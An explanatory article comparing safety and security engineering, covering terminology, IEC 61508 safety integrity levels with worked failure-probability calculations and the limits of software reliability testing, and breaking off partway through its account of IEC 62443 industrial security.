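# Safety engineering and security engineering: two traditions, their integration, and what AI assurance should take from each

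## Two disciplines and the words they use

Safety engineering and security engineering both deal with serious harm involving technical systems. Safety engineers protect people and their surroundings from system failures, while security engineers protect systems from attackers. The two disciplines developed in different industries and for a long time had little to do with each other. That changed once operators connected factories, cars and medical devices to networks, because an intruder could now cause the kind of accident that safety engineers had always attributed to worn parts and bad design. Both disciplines also matter to AI assurance, the work of providing justified confidence that an AI system will not cause unacceptable harm in use. People in that field disagree about which discipline to borrow from.

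Safety engineers and security engineers approach the same accident differently. In a chemical plant, say, a reaction inside a steel vessel gives off heat, the cooling falters and the pressure climbs. A shutdown system, made up of a pressure sensor, a small computer and a valve, should cut off the feed before the vessel reaches its limit, but the valve stays open and the vessel bursts. A safety engineer will ask what broke, while a security engineer will ask who did it. It may not be clear from the wreckage alone which question is right, because a valve jammed by corrosion and a pressure limit raised by an intruder can lead to the same damage.

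### What broke, and who did it

Safety engineers describe what broke in three steps. A fault is a flaw in the system. Suppose a programmer set the shutdown computer to act at 25 bar when the designers wanted 15. Such a fault can lie dormant for years. *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité* (2010), a French paper on critical systems and cybercrime, gives the example of a flawed instruction in a computer's memory, which has no effect until the program reaches it. At that point the fault produces an error, meaning a wrong state inside the system: the computer registers a dangerous pressure as an acceptable one. If the error shows itself in what the system does, the result is a failure, which the international standards define as the loss of the ability to perform a required function. Here the required function was closing the valve. (Some failures come from physical wear, at a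 rate that engineers can estimate, and others from mistakes in design or software that cause trouble every time the same conditions return.)

A hazard is a condition of a system that can lead to harm. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) gives a stricter definition from STPA, a hazard analysis method, in which a hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under a particular set of worst-case conditions in its surroundings. For example, rising pressure in a vessel with no working shutdown is a hazard even when nobody is close enough to be hurt.

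Security engineers have other words for the question of who did it. A threat is a possible attack, or other event, that could violate the system's security. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use. An attacker is a person or group outside the system who deliberately tries to misuse it or make it fail. (A dismissed technician with a working password counts as outside, because the technician is not part of the shutdown system.) In the plant, the threat might be that an extortionist changes the pressure limit, and the vulnerability might be that the computer accepts a new limit from any machine on the site network.

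Both disciplines mean roughly the same thing by "risk", but they differ in how they quantify it. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for people who write safety standards, defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. This summary comes from *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao, 2026), a paper on how Chinese engineers translate "safety" and "security". Security engineers can assess severity in the same way with little trouble, but not probability, because there are no field data on how often a particular person decides to attack a particular plant. This is one reason industrial security standards grade the attacker's capability instead.

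Other shared words cause more confusion because the difference in meaning is easy to miss. "Integrity" is probably the worst. Safety engineers use it to describe how dependably a safety function (an action, such as closing the valve, that brings the plant to a safe state) works when needed. In security engineering, it means that nobody has altered the data without permission. An engineer can have excellent reliability data for every part of the shutdown system and still not know whether someone has changed the pressure limit.

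"Vulnerability" also changes meaning. In the security version of STPA, analysts list vulnerabilities where the original method lists hazards, so the word means a dangerous state of the whole system. To someone who patches software, it means a hole in one program. "Fault" has a broad and a narrow sense. The 2010 French paper explicitly includes intent to harm in its account of faults, errors and failures, so malicious code counts as a fault. The word is rarely used that broadly in everyday safety practice, since Paul (2015) observes in *On The Meaning Of Security For Safety (S4S)* that safety engineering has traditionally left out malevolent behaviour altogether.

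### Cause and direction

Engineers usually separate safety from security by either the cause of harm or its direction. In the more familiar distinction, by cause, safety deals with accidents and security with malice. *Cybersecurity and Safety Co-Engineering of Cyberphysical Systems* (Kavallieratos, Katsikas and Gkioulos, 2020) reviews a method that ties security to deliberate sources of risk and safety to unintentional ones. Zhao takes the distinction by direction from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two researchers on the assurance of critical systems. In this distinction, safety concerns the harm that a system may do to its environment (everything outside the system's boundary, including people), and security concerns the harm that the environment may do to the system. Zhao adds that this is not a complete definition.

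The two tests draw different distinctions, though they agree on textbook cases such as a corroded valve and a burst vessel, or a thief copying a customer database. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) separates them. SEMA stands for system, environment, malicious and accidental, and crossing the first pair with the second gives four combinations, which the same chemical plant can illustrate.

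| | The system harms its surroundings | The surroundings harm the system |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental cause | Corrosion jams the feed valve and the vessel bursts | A river floods the control room and ruins the computers |
| Malicious cause | An intruder raises the pressure limit and the vessel bursts | An extortionist encrypts the production records, and nobody is hurt |

The corroded valve is a safety matter and the encrypted records are a security matter under either test. The classification of the other two cases depends on the test. Judged by cause, the intruder's explosion is a security matter and the flood is a safety matter. Judged by direction, the explosion is a safety matter because the plant hurt people, and the flood is a security matter because something outside damaged the plant's equipment. Calling a flood a security matter is less odd than it sounds, since information security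 managers plan for floods because they have to preserve the availability of data as well as its confidentiality and integrity.

Published definitions tend to mix the two tests, which leaves gaps and overlaps. Kriaa (2016), in *Joint safety and security modeling for risk assessment in cyber physical systems*, associates safety with accidental risks that originate from the system, and security with malicious risks. Under that wording, the flood belongs to neither discipline. *The Opportunity to Regulate Cybersecurity in the EU (and the World)* (2022) defines safety as freedom from accident or losses and security as freedom from adversarial failures. The intruder's explosion is then a breach of both, since it involves a loss and an adversary. The same paper also gives examples that fall under only one discipline. A leak of personal information has no direct safety element, and a part that snaps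 for reasons unrelated to software and injures someone has no security element.

Industries also differ in what they mean by "security". In nuclear power, it refers to theft, sabotage and other deliberate acts. Power grid engineers have long called a grid secure if it keeps running through the sudden loss of a line or a generator, usually caused by a storm. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet placed the definitions from three sectors (power grids, nuclear generation, and telecommunications and data networks) in their framework and found both inconsistencies and overlaps. They were writing for people who protect critical infrastructure, where several engineering disciplines have to work on one installation. They worried that if the safety team sorts events by cause and the security team sorts them by direction, each can believe that the intruder's explosion is the other team's job.

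Most of the argument about integrating the two disciplines concerns the cell of the table that pairs a malicious cause with harm to people.

### Separate origins

Safety engineering grew out of industries whose machines caused visible, fatal accidents. Aircraft and missile makers needed to know how often parts would fail. In the early 1960s, engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the fault tree for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. A fault tree is a diagram that traces an accident back through the combinations of failures that could produce it. Nuclear engineers later adopted it to estimate the risk of reactor accidents. The chemical industry changed after disasters such as the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough works in England, which killed 28 people and helped to bring about formal controls on hazardous plants.

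Computer security began with protecting secrets. By the late 1960s the American armed forces wanted people with different clearances to share one large computer, so they needed a way to stop one user from reading another's files. Businesses had a different priority, since a bank can survive a leaked balance more easily than a forged one. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson argued that commercial security was mainly about preventing fraud and unauthorised changes to records, which military models of secrecy did not address well. Physical accidents such as explosions were not the typical harm in either setting.

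The two disciplines also developed separate institutions. Aviation authorities, nuclear inspectorates and workplace regulators oversee safety, while data protection authorities and national cybersecurity agencies oversee much of security, though nuclear regulators often handle both. Safety engineers mostly train in mechanical, electrical or process engineering, and security engineers in computing. The International Society of Automation, which writes standards for industrial plants, has one committee for safety systems, ISA84, and another for security, ISA99. Car makers follow ISO 26262 for functional safety (the part of safety that depends on a protection system working correctly when needed) and ISO/SAE 21434 for cybersecurity.

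Safety engineers began writing standards for particular industries long before security engineers did. *Recommendations for Security and Safety Co-engineering* (Paul, 2016), an inventory from a European research project, covers safety standards for seven sectors, including railways and medical devices. Besides security standards that apply to all sectors, it has sections on security standards for only two, aerospace and nuclear power.

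Different kinds of experience may have widened the gap. Menon and Vidalis, in *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts*, point out that a security breach can continue undetected, whereas an accident is typically visible at once. Safety engineers can therefore learn a good deal from the record of past accidents, while security engineers have to assume that their record of past breaches is incomplete. Menon and Vidalis regard the aims of the two disciplines as complementary, and say the disciplines differ in techniques, methods of risk assessment and culture.

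Paul's 2015 paper names the attacks of September 11, 2001 and Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, as the events that made malice hard for safety engineers to ignore. Research on combining the disciplines was still slow to grow. In *Safety and Security Co-Analyses*, Lisova, Šljivo and Čaušević searched four databases for papers from 2012 to 2017 that contained the words "safety", "security" and "analysis". They got 13,711 results and, after reading titles, abstracts and then full texts, kept 33 that presented a relevant way of analysing both. Two of the 33 dated from 2012 and eleven from 2017, which suggests a field that was still small but growing quickly. The drop from 13,711 to 33 means little, because a search for such common words returns a lot of irrelevant material.

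### One word for both

English has two words, *safety* and *security*, though their meanings are disputed. German uses *Sicherheit* for both. French also has two words, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, but French speakers don't agree on which is which. Kriaa's thesis, written at a French university, uses *sûreté* for safety, while French airports use it for security. *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité* describes another convention, in which writers use *sécurité* for both and add a qualifier, *innocuité* (harmlessness) for safety and *confidentialité* for security. The paper concedes that confidentiality is only one part of security.

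Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, even in official documents. Three national vehicle standards have "cybersecurity" in their English titles and *xinxi anquan*, "information *anquan*", in their Chinese ones. Zhao, a computer scientist at Wuhan University, proposed in May 2026 that engineers keep *anquan* for safety and adopt *anbao*, a word already familiar from the protection of people and institutions, for security. Zhao does not want to rename laws or standards. Authors would still cite official titles but use *anbao* in their own analysis.

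Zhao considers the strongest objection to be that existing usage is too well established to change. Zhao replies that this makes the problem more pressing, because an ambiguous word ends up in requirement templates, review checklists and database fields, where there is no context to clarify it. This is plausible, but the paper supports it with constructed examples and does not count documents that engineers misread, so it is hard to say how much trouble the ambiguity causes. Having two words also does not settle which one to use. In February 2025, for example, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

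### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It is one kind of assurance case. *ASSURE 2015*, the introduction to a workshop on the subject (Denney, Habli and Pai, 2015), describes an assurance case as a reasoned argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system behaves in a certain way in a defined environment. An assurance case about resistance to attack is called a security case. Regulations and standards in defence, aviation, car making and healthcare increasingly require or recommend assurance cases before a system goes into service.

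For the chemical reactor, the top-level claim might be that this vessel, running this reaction at this site, is acceptably safe. The argument breaks that claim into smaller ones: that analysts have identified the hazards, including overpressure; that the shutdown system closes the feed valve at 15 bar, well below the vessel's burst pressure; and that the system fails seldom enough for the remaining risk to be tolerable. Each of these claims needs evidence: the record of the hazard analysis, the strength calculation for the vessel, test results for the valve, and failure data for the sensor.

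People tend to neglect the argument, but test reports without one are not a safety case. The valve tests show that the valve closes on command. To conclude that the vessel will not burst, a reader also needs a reason to believe that the command will come, which depends on the sensor, the computer and the pressure limit stored in the computer. Changes to the system can also make a safety case invalid, so Menon and Vidalis advise engineers to develop it in parallel with the system and update it whenever the system changes.

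A fact that would overturn a claim is called a defeater, and it can come from outside the discipline of the people who wrote the case. Zhao gives the example of an automated car whose safety case claims that the designers have dealt with every hazardous scenario they identified. An attacker gets past the signature check on software updates and installs one that alters a threshold in the car's perception system. The claim is then false, even if the hazard analysis was thorough by its own standards. Zhao worries that a reviewer who sees only an *anquan* problem will ask whether the list of hazards is complete and will not think to ask for a threat model.

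## How functional safety works under IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety. It covers protection systems with electrical, electronic or programmable parts in any industry, from railway signals to radiotherapy machines. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical technology, published the first edition between 1998 and 2000. The second edition, from 2010, is still current while a committee prepares a third. Committees in particular industries have based their own standards on IEC 61508, such as IEC 61511 for process plants and ISO 26262 for cars.

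Functional safety covers only protection that must detect a condition and act on it. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005), an introduction to the standard, gives the example of an electric motor that can overheat. A heat sensor that switches the motor off in time is functional safety. Insulation that withstands the heat protects against the same hazard but is not functional safety, because it does neither. IEC regards removing or reducing hazards through design as the more important method. For the chemical reactor with the shutdown valve, that might mean a stronger vessel or a gentler reaction, with the shutdown system dealing with the remaining risk.

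### From a hazard to a required risk reduction

Engineers use hazard analysis to determine what a safety function must do, and risk assessment to determine how dependably it must do it. IEC gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which workers lift for cleaning. The hazard analysis might show that a brake must act before the cover has risen 5 mm, and that the blade must stop within one second. In the risk assessment, engineers then consider how bad an injury would be, from a bruise to an amputation, and how often anyone lifts the cover. The brake must be more dependable if workers lift the cover many times a day than if they lift it once a month.

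In a chemical plant, a team usually does the hazard analysis. They go through the drawings pipe by pipe and ask what would happen if, say, there were no flow or too much pressure. For the reactor, they identify overpressure as a hazard and define the safety function as closing the feed valve at 15 bar. The specification should also set a time limit. In a similar example from IEC (2022), a valve has to open within two seconds once the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar.

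The risk assessment starts with the plant as it would be without the shutdown system. Suppose the cooling fails badly enough to threaten the vessel about once in ten years, and a burst would probably kill one person. The company will tolerate such an accident no more than once in 20,000 years, so the protection as a whole must make it 2,000 times rarer. If a mechanical relief valve on the vessel can be relied on to cut the risk by a factor of 10, the shutdown system must cut it by a further factor of 200.

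Two of these numbers are open to question. The tolerable frequency depends on a social judgement that someone has to make before the calculation can begin. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the standard's volume of definitions, defines tolerable risk as risk that is accepted in a given context on the basis of society's current values. The factor of 10 for the relief valve is valid only if the valve is independent of the shutdown system. Rausand, who teaches system reliability at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, counts a layer of protection as independent if engineers can show that no shared cause could disable it together with another layer. If the reaction produces a sticky residue that can clog the relief valve and also jam the feed valve, the company cannot claim the full factor of 10. If it can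 claim no reduction for the relief valve, the shutdown system must provide the whole factor of 2,000.

Many plants lack the data for a calculation like this. The standard also permits qualitative methods, such as a matrix that combines categories of likelihood, from "frequent" to "incredible", with categories of consequence.

### The life cycle

Hazard analysis and risk assessment come early in the standard's safety life cycle, a sequence of 16 phases from the first concept to the scrapping of the equipment. In the first five, engineers define the scope, analyse the hazards and assign each protective measure a share of the risk reduction. In the next eight, they plan, build, install and validate the system. The last three are operation and maintenance, modification, and decommissioning. Within this life cycle, system hardware and software each have their own, more detailed one.

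The case for covering all these phases rests partly on a study by the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, which traced 34 incidents involving control systems to the phase in which each one's primary cause arose. IEC reports that 44% of the causes came from the specification, 15% from design and implementation, 6% from installation and commissioning, 15% from operation and maintenance, and 20% from changes after commissioning. About two thirds of the causes were therefore present before the equipment went into service. The exact percentages mean little because the sample is small and includes only systems that had incidents. Still, the study suggests that better components alone would not have prevented most of these incidents.

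In an answer that Omron's *Is IEC 61508 Only Concerned About Ensuring Safety By Improving Reliability?* reproduces, IEC explains that a safety function must be the right one as well as dependable. For example, a valve that always closes at 25 bar does not protect a vessel that needs it to close at 15 bar.

### The four safety integrity levels

The required dependability determines the function's safety integrity level (SIL). There are four levels, each ten times stricter than the one below. The standard has two scales, because some safety functions act rarely and others all the time. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, such as the reactor shutdown, the measure is the average probability that it fails when called on. For one that acts more often or continuously, such as a drive that keeps a machine below a dangerous speed, the measure is the frequency of dangerous failures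 per hour.

| SIL | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Risk reduction for an on-demand function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 to 100,000 |

A safety function's risk reduction is one divided by its probability of failure. For example, IEC describes a hazard that would kill one person about every ten years if nothing prevented it. A safety function with a risk reduction of 80, which falls in SIL 1, would lengthen that interval to about 800 years without making the accident any less deadly.

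With credit for the relief valve, the reactor needs a risk reduction factor of 200, which means a failure probability of at most 5 × 10⁻³, or SIL 2. Without that credit, the factor rises to 2,000 and the failure probability must be at most 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is SIL 3.

A SIL applies to a whole safety function, from sensor to computer to valve. Manufacturers advertise "SIL 3" sensors, but this can only mean that the sensor is suitable for use in a SIL 3 function, and connecting it to a poor valve will not produce such a function.

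The IEC also does not let engineers set a failure target below 10⁻⁵ per demand, or 10⁻⁹ per hour, for a function that a single protection system carries out. It considers these the lowest targets that fairly complex systems can currently achieve, though simpler systems may do better.

### Why wear gets a number and design mistakes do not

Engineers can estimate a failure rate for valves because corrosion, fatigue and ageing wear out thousands of similar valves at different times, and plants record when they fail. Engineers can predict fairly well how many valves will stick in a year, but not which ones. The standard's term for this kind of failure is random hardware failure. A note to the definition, quoted in the mailing-list post *Systematic and random error in systems*, gives this predictability as a major difference from systematic failures, whose rates engineers cannot predict accurately.

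Systematic faults are mistakes in a specification, design, program or procedure. The wrong pressure limit of 25 bar is one, and it will defeat the shutdown system in every plant that runs the same program, so running 1,000 copies does not give 1,000 independent pieces of evidence about the fault. Correcting the program removes the fault permanently, whereas a new valve starts to wear as soon as it is in service. *Random versus Systematic Failures*, a paper from the safety consultancy exida, gives this as the standards committee's reason for including random failures in the probability calculation but not systematic ones.

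The boundary between random and systematic failure is partly a convention. The IEC lists human error among the causes of systematic failure. But a definition under *Random Failure* in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, counts errors that people make in routine work through tiredness or inattention as random, because those may also occur at a predictable rate.

IEC 61508 addresses systematic faults, which the calculation leaves out, by setting out techniques for preventing or catching mistakes at each SIL. In the 1970s designers concentrated on random hardware failures, and IEC says SILs were invented because systematic failures were becoming more important in complex systems. The techniques cover how engineers write specifications, review designs, manage changes and test programs, and they become more demanding as the level rises. For example, testing every branch in the code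 may be enough for software at a modest level, but at a high level developers may have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, which takes many more tests.

IEC 61508 also sets requirements for software tools, which it puts in three classes according to the damage they can do. A text editor that generates no code is in the lowest class. A test program is in the middle class, because it can miss a fault but cannot create one. A compiler is in the highest class, because it produces the code that will run in the plant and can introduce a fault into a correctly written program.

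IEC bases these requirements on experience and judgement from industry, and states that the probability of systematic failure "cannot in general be quantified". However, developers who have met all the requirements for the level may claim that the function achieves its numerical target.

To verify a SIL, engineers check three things, and the weakest result sets the SIL the design achieves. The calculated probability of random hardware failure must be low enough. The design must meet minimum requirements for redundancy, which limit how much engineers can claim from optimistic failure data. Every element must also have sufficient systematic capability, the standard's grade for how well its development guarded against mistakes.

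### An overpressure trip, worked through

Engineers call this kind of automatic shutdown a trip. Dangerous undetected failures matter most in the calculation. They would stop the trip from working, and no alarm reveals them. For example, a valve that has stuck open looks the same as a working one until it has to close. A valve that closes when it shouldn't interrupts production, but the vessel stays safe.

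Technicians find such failures through proof tests, in which they operate the whole chain and repair anything that does not work. Suppose the reactor's sensor, computer and valve together have a dangerous undetected failure rate, λ, of 10⁻⁶ per hour, or about one failure in 114 years. The technicians test the trip once a year, so the interval T between tests is 8,760 hours.

Immediately after a test, the probability that the trip has failed is close to zero. It then grows almost in a straight line, to about λt after t hours and λT just before the next test. The average over the year is half the final value:

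λT/2 = 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻³

This is in the SIL 2 band and corresponds to a risk reduction factor of about 228, slightly more than the 200 the reactor needs when the relief valve is counted as protection. Testing twice a year would halve the failure probability to 2.2 × 10⁻³, which is still in the SIL 2 band.

The formula assumes that a test leaves the trip as good as new. The *Glossary* from the French engineering publisher Techniques de l'Ingénieur lists this as an assumption in Part 6 of the standard, which gives guidance on the calculations. A technician who checks that the valve moves, but not that it shuts off the flow, may miss some failures. If the yearly test misses 10% of failures, and nobody finds those during a 20-year service life, the average probability over that life rises to about 1.3 × 10⁻². This puts the trip in the SIL 1 band, even though the equipment and test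 schedule are the same.

Now suppose the relief valve gets no credit and the reactor needs a risk reduction of 2,000. The obvious solution is a second channel, with its own sensor, computer and valve, arranged so that either channel can stop the feed. Engineers call this a one-out-of-two design. If the channels failed independently, the probability that both had failed t hours after a test would be (λt)², and its average over the interval would be:

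(λT)²/3 ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻⁵

(The divisor is 3, rather than the 4 that squaring the single-channel result would give, because both channels are most likely to be out of order late in the interval.) Two ordinary SIL 2 channels thus seem to give a failure probability in the SIL 4 band.

Channels are rarely that independent. Both sensors may sit on the same clogged pipe, or one technician may calibrate them both wrongly on the same afternoon. These are common-cause failures, in which one shared cause disables several redundant parts. The simplest way to include them is to assume that a fixed share of each channel's failures, β, comes from causes that affect both channels. With β at 5%, the calculation has one term for independent failures and one for shared failures:

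((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2 ≈ 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ + 2.19 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁴

The resulting probability of failure on demand is in the SIL 3 band and gives a risk reduction factor of about 4,100, which is enough for the reactor. Shared failures account for about 90% of that probability. Because of them, adding the second channel makes the trip only about 18 times less likely to fail, compared with about 170 times if the channels were completely independent.

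This tells the designers where to spend their money. Under the simple model, a third identical channel would almost eliminate the term for independent failures and reduce the total only from 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. Separate pipe connections, sensors of a different type and a different technician for each channel would all help more, since they reduce β. (β describes accidents, so it offers no guidance on an intruder who changes both pressure limits.)

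The value of β is also much less certain than it looks in the formula. IGEM, the British professional institution for gas engineers, notes in its guidance that the basic model suits a pair of redundant items and that β needs adjusting for larger groups. No empirical data support the available adjustments, which IGEM considers conjecture. In this example, a β of 2% would give about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ and a β of 10% about 4.6 × 10⁻⁴. Both are in the SIL 3 band, so the conclusion still holds, but the second decimal place of the result is not meaningful.

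Even a perfect value of β would not justify calling this a SIL 3 trip, because the calculation covers only hardware. If both computers run the program with the 25-bar limit, both channels will fail on every demand, so the true probability of failure will be one. The developers also have to meet the SIL 3 requirements for avoiding systematic faults.

### What failure-free testing can prove

An alternative to prescribing techniques is to run the software for a long time and see whether it fails. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much this can prove for requirements such as the limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for some critical aircraft equipment. If the equipment just meets this requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years still has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure.

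They gave testing every advantage. The test conditions match real use, the program fails at some constant but unknown rate, and it runs for t₀ hours without a single failure. For an observer with no previous opinion about the failure rate, the probability that the program will run for another t hours without failing is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. To have an even chance of surviving 10⁹ hours, it must already have run for 10⁹ hours without failing, or about 114,000 years.

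An observer who does have a previous opinion can reach a stronger conclusion, but mostly because of that opinion. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants an even chance of 10⁶ failure-free hours and can test for only 10³ hours. This person essentially has to believe the 10⁶ figure before testing begins, because the test adds very little evidence.

Finding and fixing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem. In test data from one command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total running time rose almost twelvefold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so testers wait increasingly long to find faults that matter less. Each repair can also introduce a new fault, so trusting a repair to a safety-critical program requires another long run without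 failure.

Testing can still provide useful evidence at the lower SILs. If a shutdown program fails on one demand in 1,000, the chance that it will pass 4,600 realistic and independent tests in a row is about 1%. Passing them all is therefore good evidence that a program meets the strict end of SIL 2, and at ten minutes a test it takes about a month. Equally strong evidence for a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ per demand, the strict end of SIL 4, would take about 460,000 tests, or nearly nine years at the same pace.

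Faster computers have made long test runs more practical since 1993. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that developers can now simulate very extensive testing. Other doubts remain, such as whether the simulated plant behaves like the real one and whether the program that checks the results can recognise a wrong answer. They also object to being credited with a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴, on what anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available, so it would differ between a nuclear protection system of a few lines of code and an air traffic control network.

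### What a SIL means for software

The main criticism of the standard follows from the gap between the reliability developers can test for and the reliability the higher levels imply. A SIL 3 label on a trip implies fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands. Field data support that figure for the valve, but for the software it rests on the developers having followed the techniques for SIL 3, and usually nobody has measured how often software developed this way fails.

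Specialists who work with the standard make this criticism themselves. In a 2020 mailing-list exchange, which Olwen (2020) quotes, Martyn Thomas wrote that IEC 61508 ignores the probability that a hardware design is incorrect, and Peter Bernard Ladkin agreed that it ignores probabilities for systematic failures. Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that the people who depend on the standard still did not agree on what following the practices for a given SIL proves about the finished system. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* also points out that the standard's software part highly recommends probabilistic testing for validation at SIL 4, even though, according to a later part, very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

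A good record with the same method would give only limited assurance about the next project. Littlewood and Strigini imagine a development method that has succeeded in all n of its past projects. For someone who starts with no opinion about the method, the probability that the next project will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones and that somebody checked whether each of them succeeded.

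Having two teams write the program separately does not solve the problem either. Experiments have found that two versions are more reliable than one, but by much less than if they failed independently. Some inputs are harder than others, and if one team mishandles an input, the other is more likely to mishandle it too, so multiplying the two failure probabilities gives too low a figure. This is the common-cause problem again, but here not even a rough value for β is available.

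Defenders of the standard can answer that the alternatives are worse. A standard that counted only what engineers can measure would cover the valve but omit the specification, where the largest group of incidents in the British study began. One that required a measured failure rate for software would, at the higher levels, require a figure that nobody can supply before the system enters service. The floor on claims also limits how far anyone can take the convention. Other safety-critical fields rely on similar reasoning. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing is insufficient for the most critical conventional systems and that developers also need a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which disciplined development is meant to provide.

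Some engineers go further and reject probabilities for design faults altogether. Littlewood and Strigini report that practitioners they respect think such figures waste resources and encourage self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini reply that anyone who prefers one set of practices to another must think it more likely to produce a safe system, which is already a claim about probability.

The defence supports prescribing good practice, which Littlewood and Strigini themselves call a reasonable approach in principle. It gives much weaker support for attaching a failure rate to the result, because being unable to measure the rate is no reason to believe a particular value. A SIL for software is better understood as a grade of how carefully people worked, and its probability as a target they have agreed to treat as met.

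Littlewood and Strigini propose making better use of the evidence by estimating the chance that a program has no dangerous faults, which they call its probability of perfection. Techniques for avoiding and removing faults bear most directly on this probability. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the trip's software is perfect, and that if it is not, it fails on at most one demand in 100. The overall probability of a software failure on demand is then at most 0.1 × 0.01, or 10⁻³. Applying this method requires knowing how often programs developed to a given SIL turn out to be free of dangerous faults. In 2011 they found little hard evidence of that kind, and nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that developers had formally "proved" turned out to be false.

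## How industrial security works under IEC 62443

IEC 62443 is the main international series of standards for protecting industrial control systems from attack. The International Society of Automation (ISA) began work on it in 2002 and now develops it with IEC. It was written for process plants such as refineries and chemical works, and engineers have since applied it to buildings, medical devices and transport. Companies that follow it plan for an attacker with a stated level of capability.

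### Why past failures do not predict the next attack

Unlike corrosion in a valve, an attacker looks for the weakest point and can return with a different plan after a failed attempt. Security engineers therefore conclude that a record of past failures, which helps predict how many valves will stick next year, is a poor guide to the next attack.

Suppose there are three routes to the reactor's shutdown computer, and the defences stop a particular intruder 99% of the time on two of them and 50% of the time on the third. If attempts were spread over the routes at random, the defences would stop about 83% of them. But an intruder who can tell which route is weakest will always use the third, so the defences will stop only 50% of attempts, and spending more on the other two routes will not change that. If each attempt independently had a 50% chance of success, the intruder would get in within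 five attempts about 97% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because the intruder learns from each failure, and the defenders can too if they notice it.

Two attacks on Ukraine's power grid show how quickly attackers can change their method. In December 2015, they took over operators' workstations and opened circuit breakers by remote control. A year later, malware called CrashOverride sent commands straight to substation equipment. A company that had prepared only for a repeat of the 2015 attack would have guarded the operators' workstations, which the later attack bypassed.

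A clean record is also hard to interpret, because ten years without an intrusion may only mean that nobody tried. The risk can also change overnight if someone publishes a flaw in a controller, because every plant with that model is then exposed. In this respect a vulnerability is like a systematic fault, such as the wrong pressure limit of 25 bar, but an attacker can create the triggering conditions instead of waiting for them to occur.

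This argument is strongest for a deliberate attack on a particular plant. *Security of Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, an overview from ISA's cybersecurity alliance (ISAGCA), includes WannaCry and NotPetya in its list of notable attacks on control systems. Both were malware that spread in 2017 to many companies nobody had singled out, and past frequencies are of some use for attacks like these.

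### Owner, integrator and supplier

Under IEC 62443, a control system includes the people who run it and the procedures they follow, as well as the hardware and software. The series divides the work of securing this system among three main roles.

| Role | At the reactor | Main tasks | Main parts of the series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset owner | The chemical company | Runs the security programme, assesses risk, sets target levels | 2-1, 3-2 |
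| Integrator | The engineering firm that installs the trip | Designs, configures and tests the system | 2-4, 3-3 |
| Product supplier | The maker of the shutdown computer | Develops the product securely and supports it | 4-1, 4-2 |

Maintenance contractors have a separate role, which Part 2-4 also covers. Any of these parties can leave the system open to attack. The supplier might ship the computer with a default password, the integrator might forget to change it, and the company might let a whole shift share a password. The company is accountable for the result, so it has to write security requirements into its contracts.

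Part 4-1 sets out a secure development life cycle for suppliers, from defining security requirements through design, coding and testing to handling defects and issuing updates. It includes threat modelling, in which developers draw how data move through the product, mark each point where data arrive from a less trusted source, and list what an attacker could do there. For the shutdown computer, one such point is the network port that accepts new pressure limits. Before releasing the product, developers must address the problems they find, and afterwards they must update the threat model periodically.

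Assessors grade these processes on four maturity levels, from improvised work to continuous improvement. These are separate from the security levels, which describe technical features, so a supplier with excellent procedures may still sell a product with few protections.

### Zones, conduits and the seven requirements

Part 3-2 of IEC 62443, *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2020), covers risk assessment. It begins by stating that there is "no simple recipe" for securing a control system, because plants differ in their threats, weaknesses and possible consequences, and in how much risk their owners will tolerate.

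The owner first marks the system's boundary and all its access points, then estimates the worst that an intruder could do. The hazard analysis has already identified the worst case for the reactor, a burst that would probably kill one person.

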